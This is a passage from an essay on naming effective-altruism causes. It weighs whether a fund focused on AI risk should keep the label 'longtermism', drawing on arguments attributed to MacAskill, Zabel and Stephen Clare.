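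The honest label therefore differs from person to person. Calling the researcher who replied to Barnes a longtermist would be as misleading as a committed longtermist avoiding the word. Lizka suggests reserving the word for projects that really aim to improve the long-term future, and explaining which sense one means when applying it to a group of causes.

The other reason to keep the name is MacAskill's advice to promote goals and not just means. The history of the Long-Term Future Fund gives this advice some support. Its remit covered the whole long-term future, so its managers could move towards AI as they came to think it more important, without changing what they had promised donors. If AI turned out to be much less dangerous than the Transformative AI Fund's founders expect, that fund would have to narrow its work or change its purpose, whereas a longtermist fund could move to the next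 most important problem.

Zabel favoured the new name but thought the older terms were still useful for the things they refer to. She imagined that the welfare of digital minds might one day look more important than preventing misaligned AI, and that the two aims might conflict. People who had joined only to prevent a catastrophe might then oppose those who had recruited them.

These arguments show why a fund with long-term goals should state those goals, but it can do so without the word "longtermism". Stephen Clare suggested "caring for future generations", which he thought has warmer associations and connects with environmentalism and indigenous traditions. Unlike "global catastrophic risk", it also gives people a reason to distinguish a disaster that humanity survives from one that it doesn't. But it would describe the researcher who replied to Barnes no better than "longtermist" does.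 When a cause's supporters disagree about whom they are helping, it is more accurate to list their reasons separately, as Townsend did for Giving What We Can.
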